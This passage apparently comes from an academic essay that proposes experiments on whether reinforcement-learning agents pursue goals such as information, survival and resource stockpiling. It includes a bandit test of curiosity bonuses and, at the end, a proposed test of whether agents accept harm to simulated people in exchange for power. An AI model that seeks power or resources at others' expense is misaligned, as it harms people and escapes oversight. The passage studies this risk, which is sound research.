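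Automated searches could test whether the designers merely borrowed their ideas from psychology. Alet and colleagues' search was too narrow for this because it covered only curiosity algorithms. A better search would start with a much wider range of rewards, in worlds where agents could die, store goods between tasks and change their own goals. If it repeatedly found rewards for survival and for stockpiling resources, both of which designers have mostly left out, borrowing could not easily explain the result.

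Testing Goal Pursuit requires agents with no bonus. Suppose an agent knows that one lever gives an average reward of 0.6, while another gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that a single try will reveal. Trying the unknown lever gives up 0.1 on average, but being able to choose the better lever afterwards gains the agent an average of 0.08 on each later attempt. The agent should therefore try the unknown lever only if at least two attempts remain afterwards. An agent with a novelty bonus greater than 0.1 would try it even on the last attempt. Rentschler and Roberts's tasks ended at random, so their model had no way to identify the last attempt. Researchers could instead tell the agent how many attempts remain and count how often it tries the unknown lever, which would be more informative than its score.

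Byrnes has also suggested that designers might let a curiosity reward fade once an agent is capable enough to see for itself why information is useful. This would be a good test of why the agent seeks information. An agent that kept looking only for information that helped with its task would be pursuing information as a means. If the agent stopped looking altogether, the curiosity reward had been motivating its search.

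None of these experiments would test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. To test it, researchers would need to build agents that, like Thorstad, have several values, and offer them increasing amounts of power that would do increasing harm to simulated people. They would then measure how much harm the agents accepted before turning the power down.
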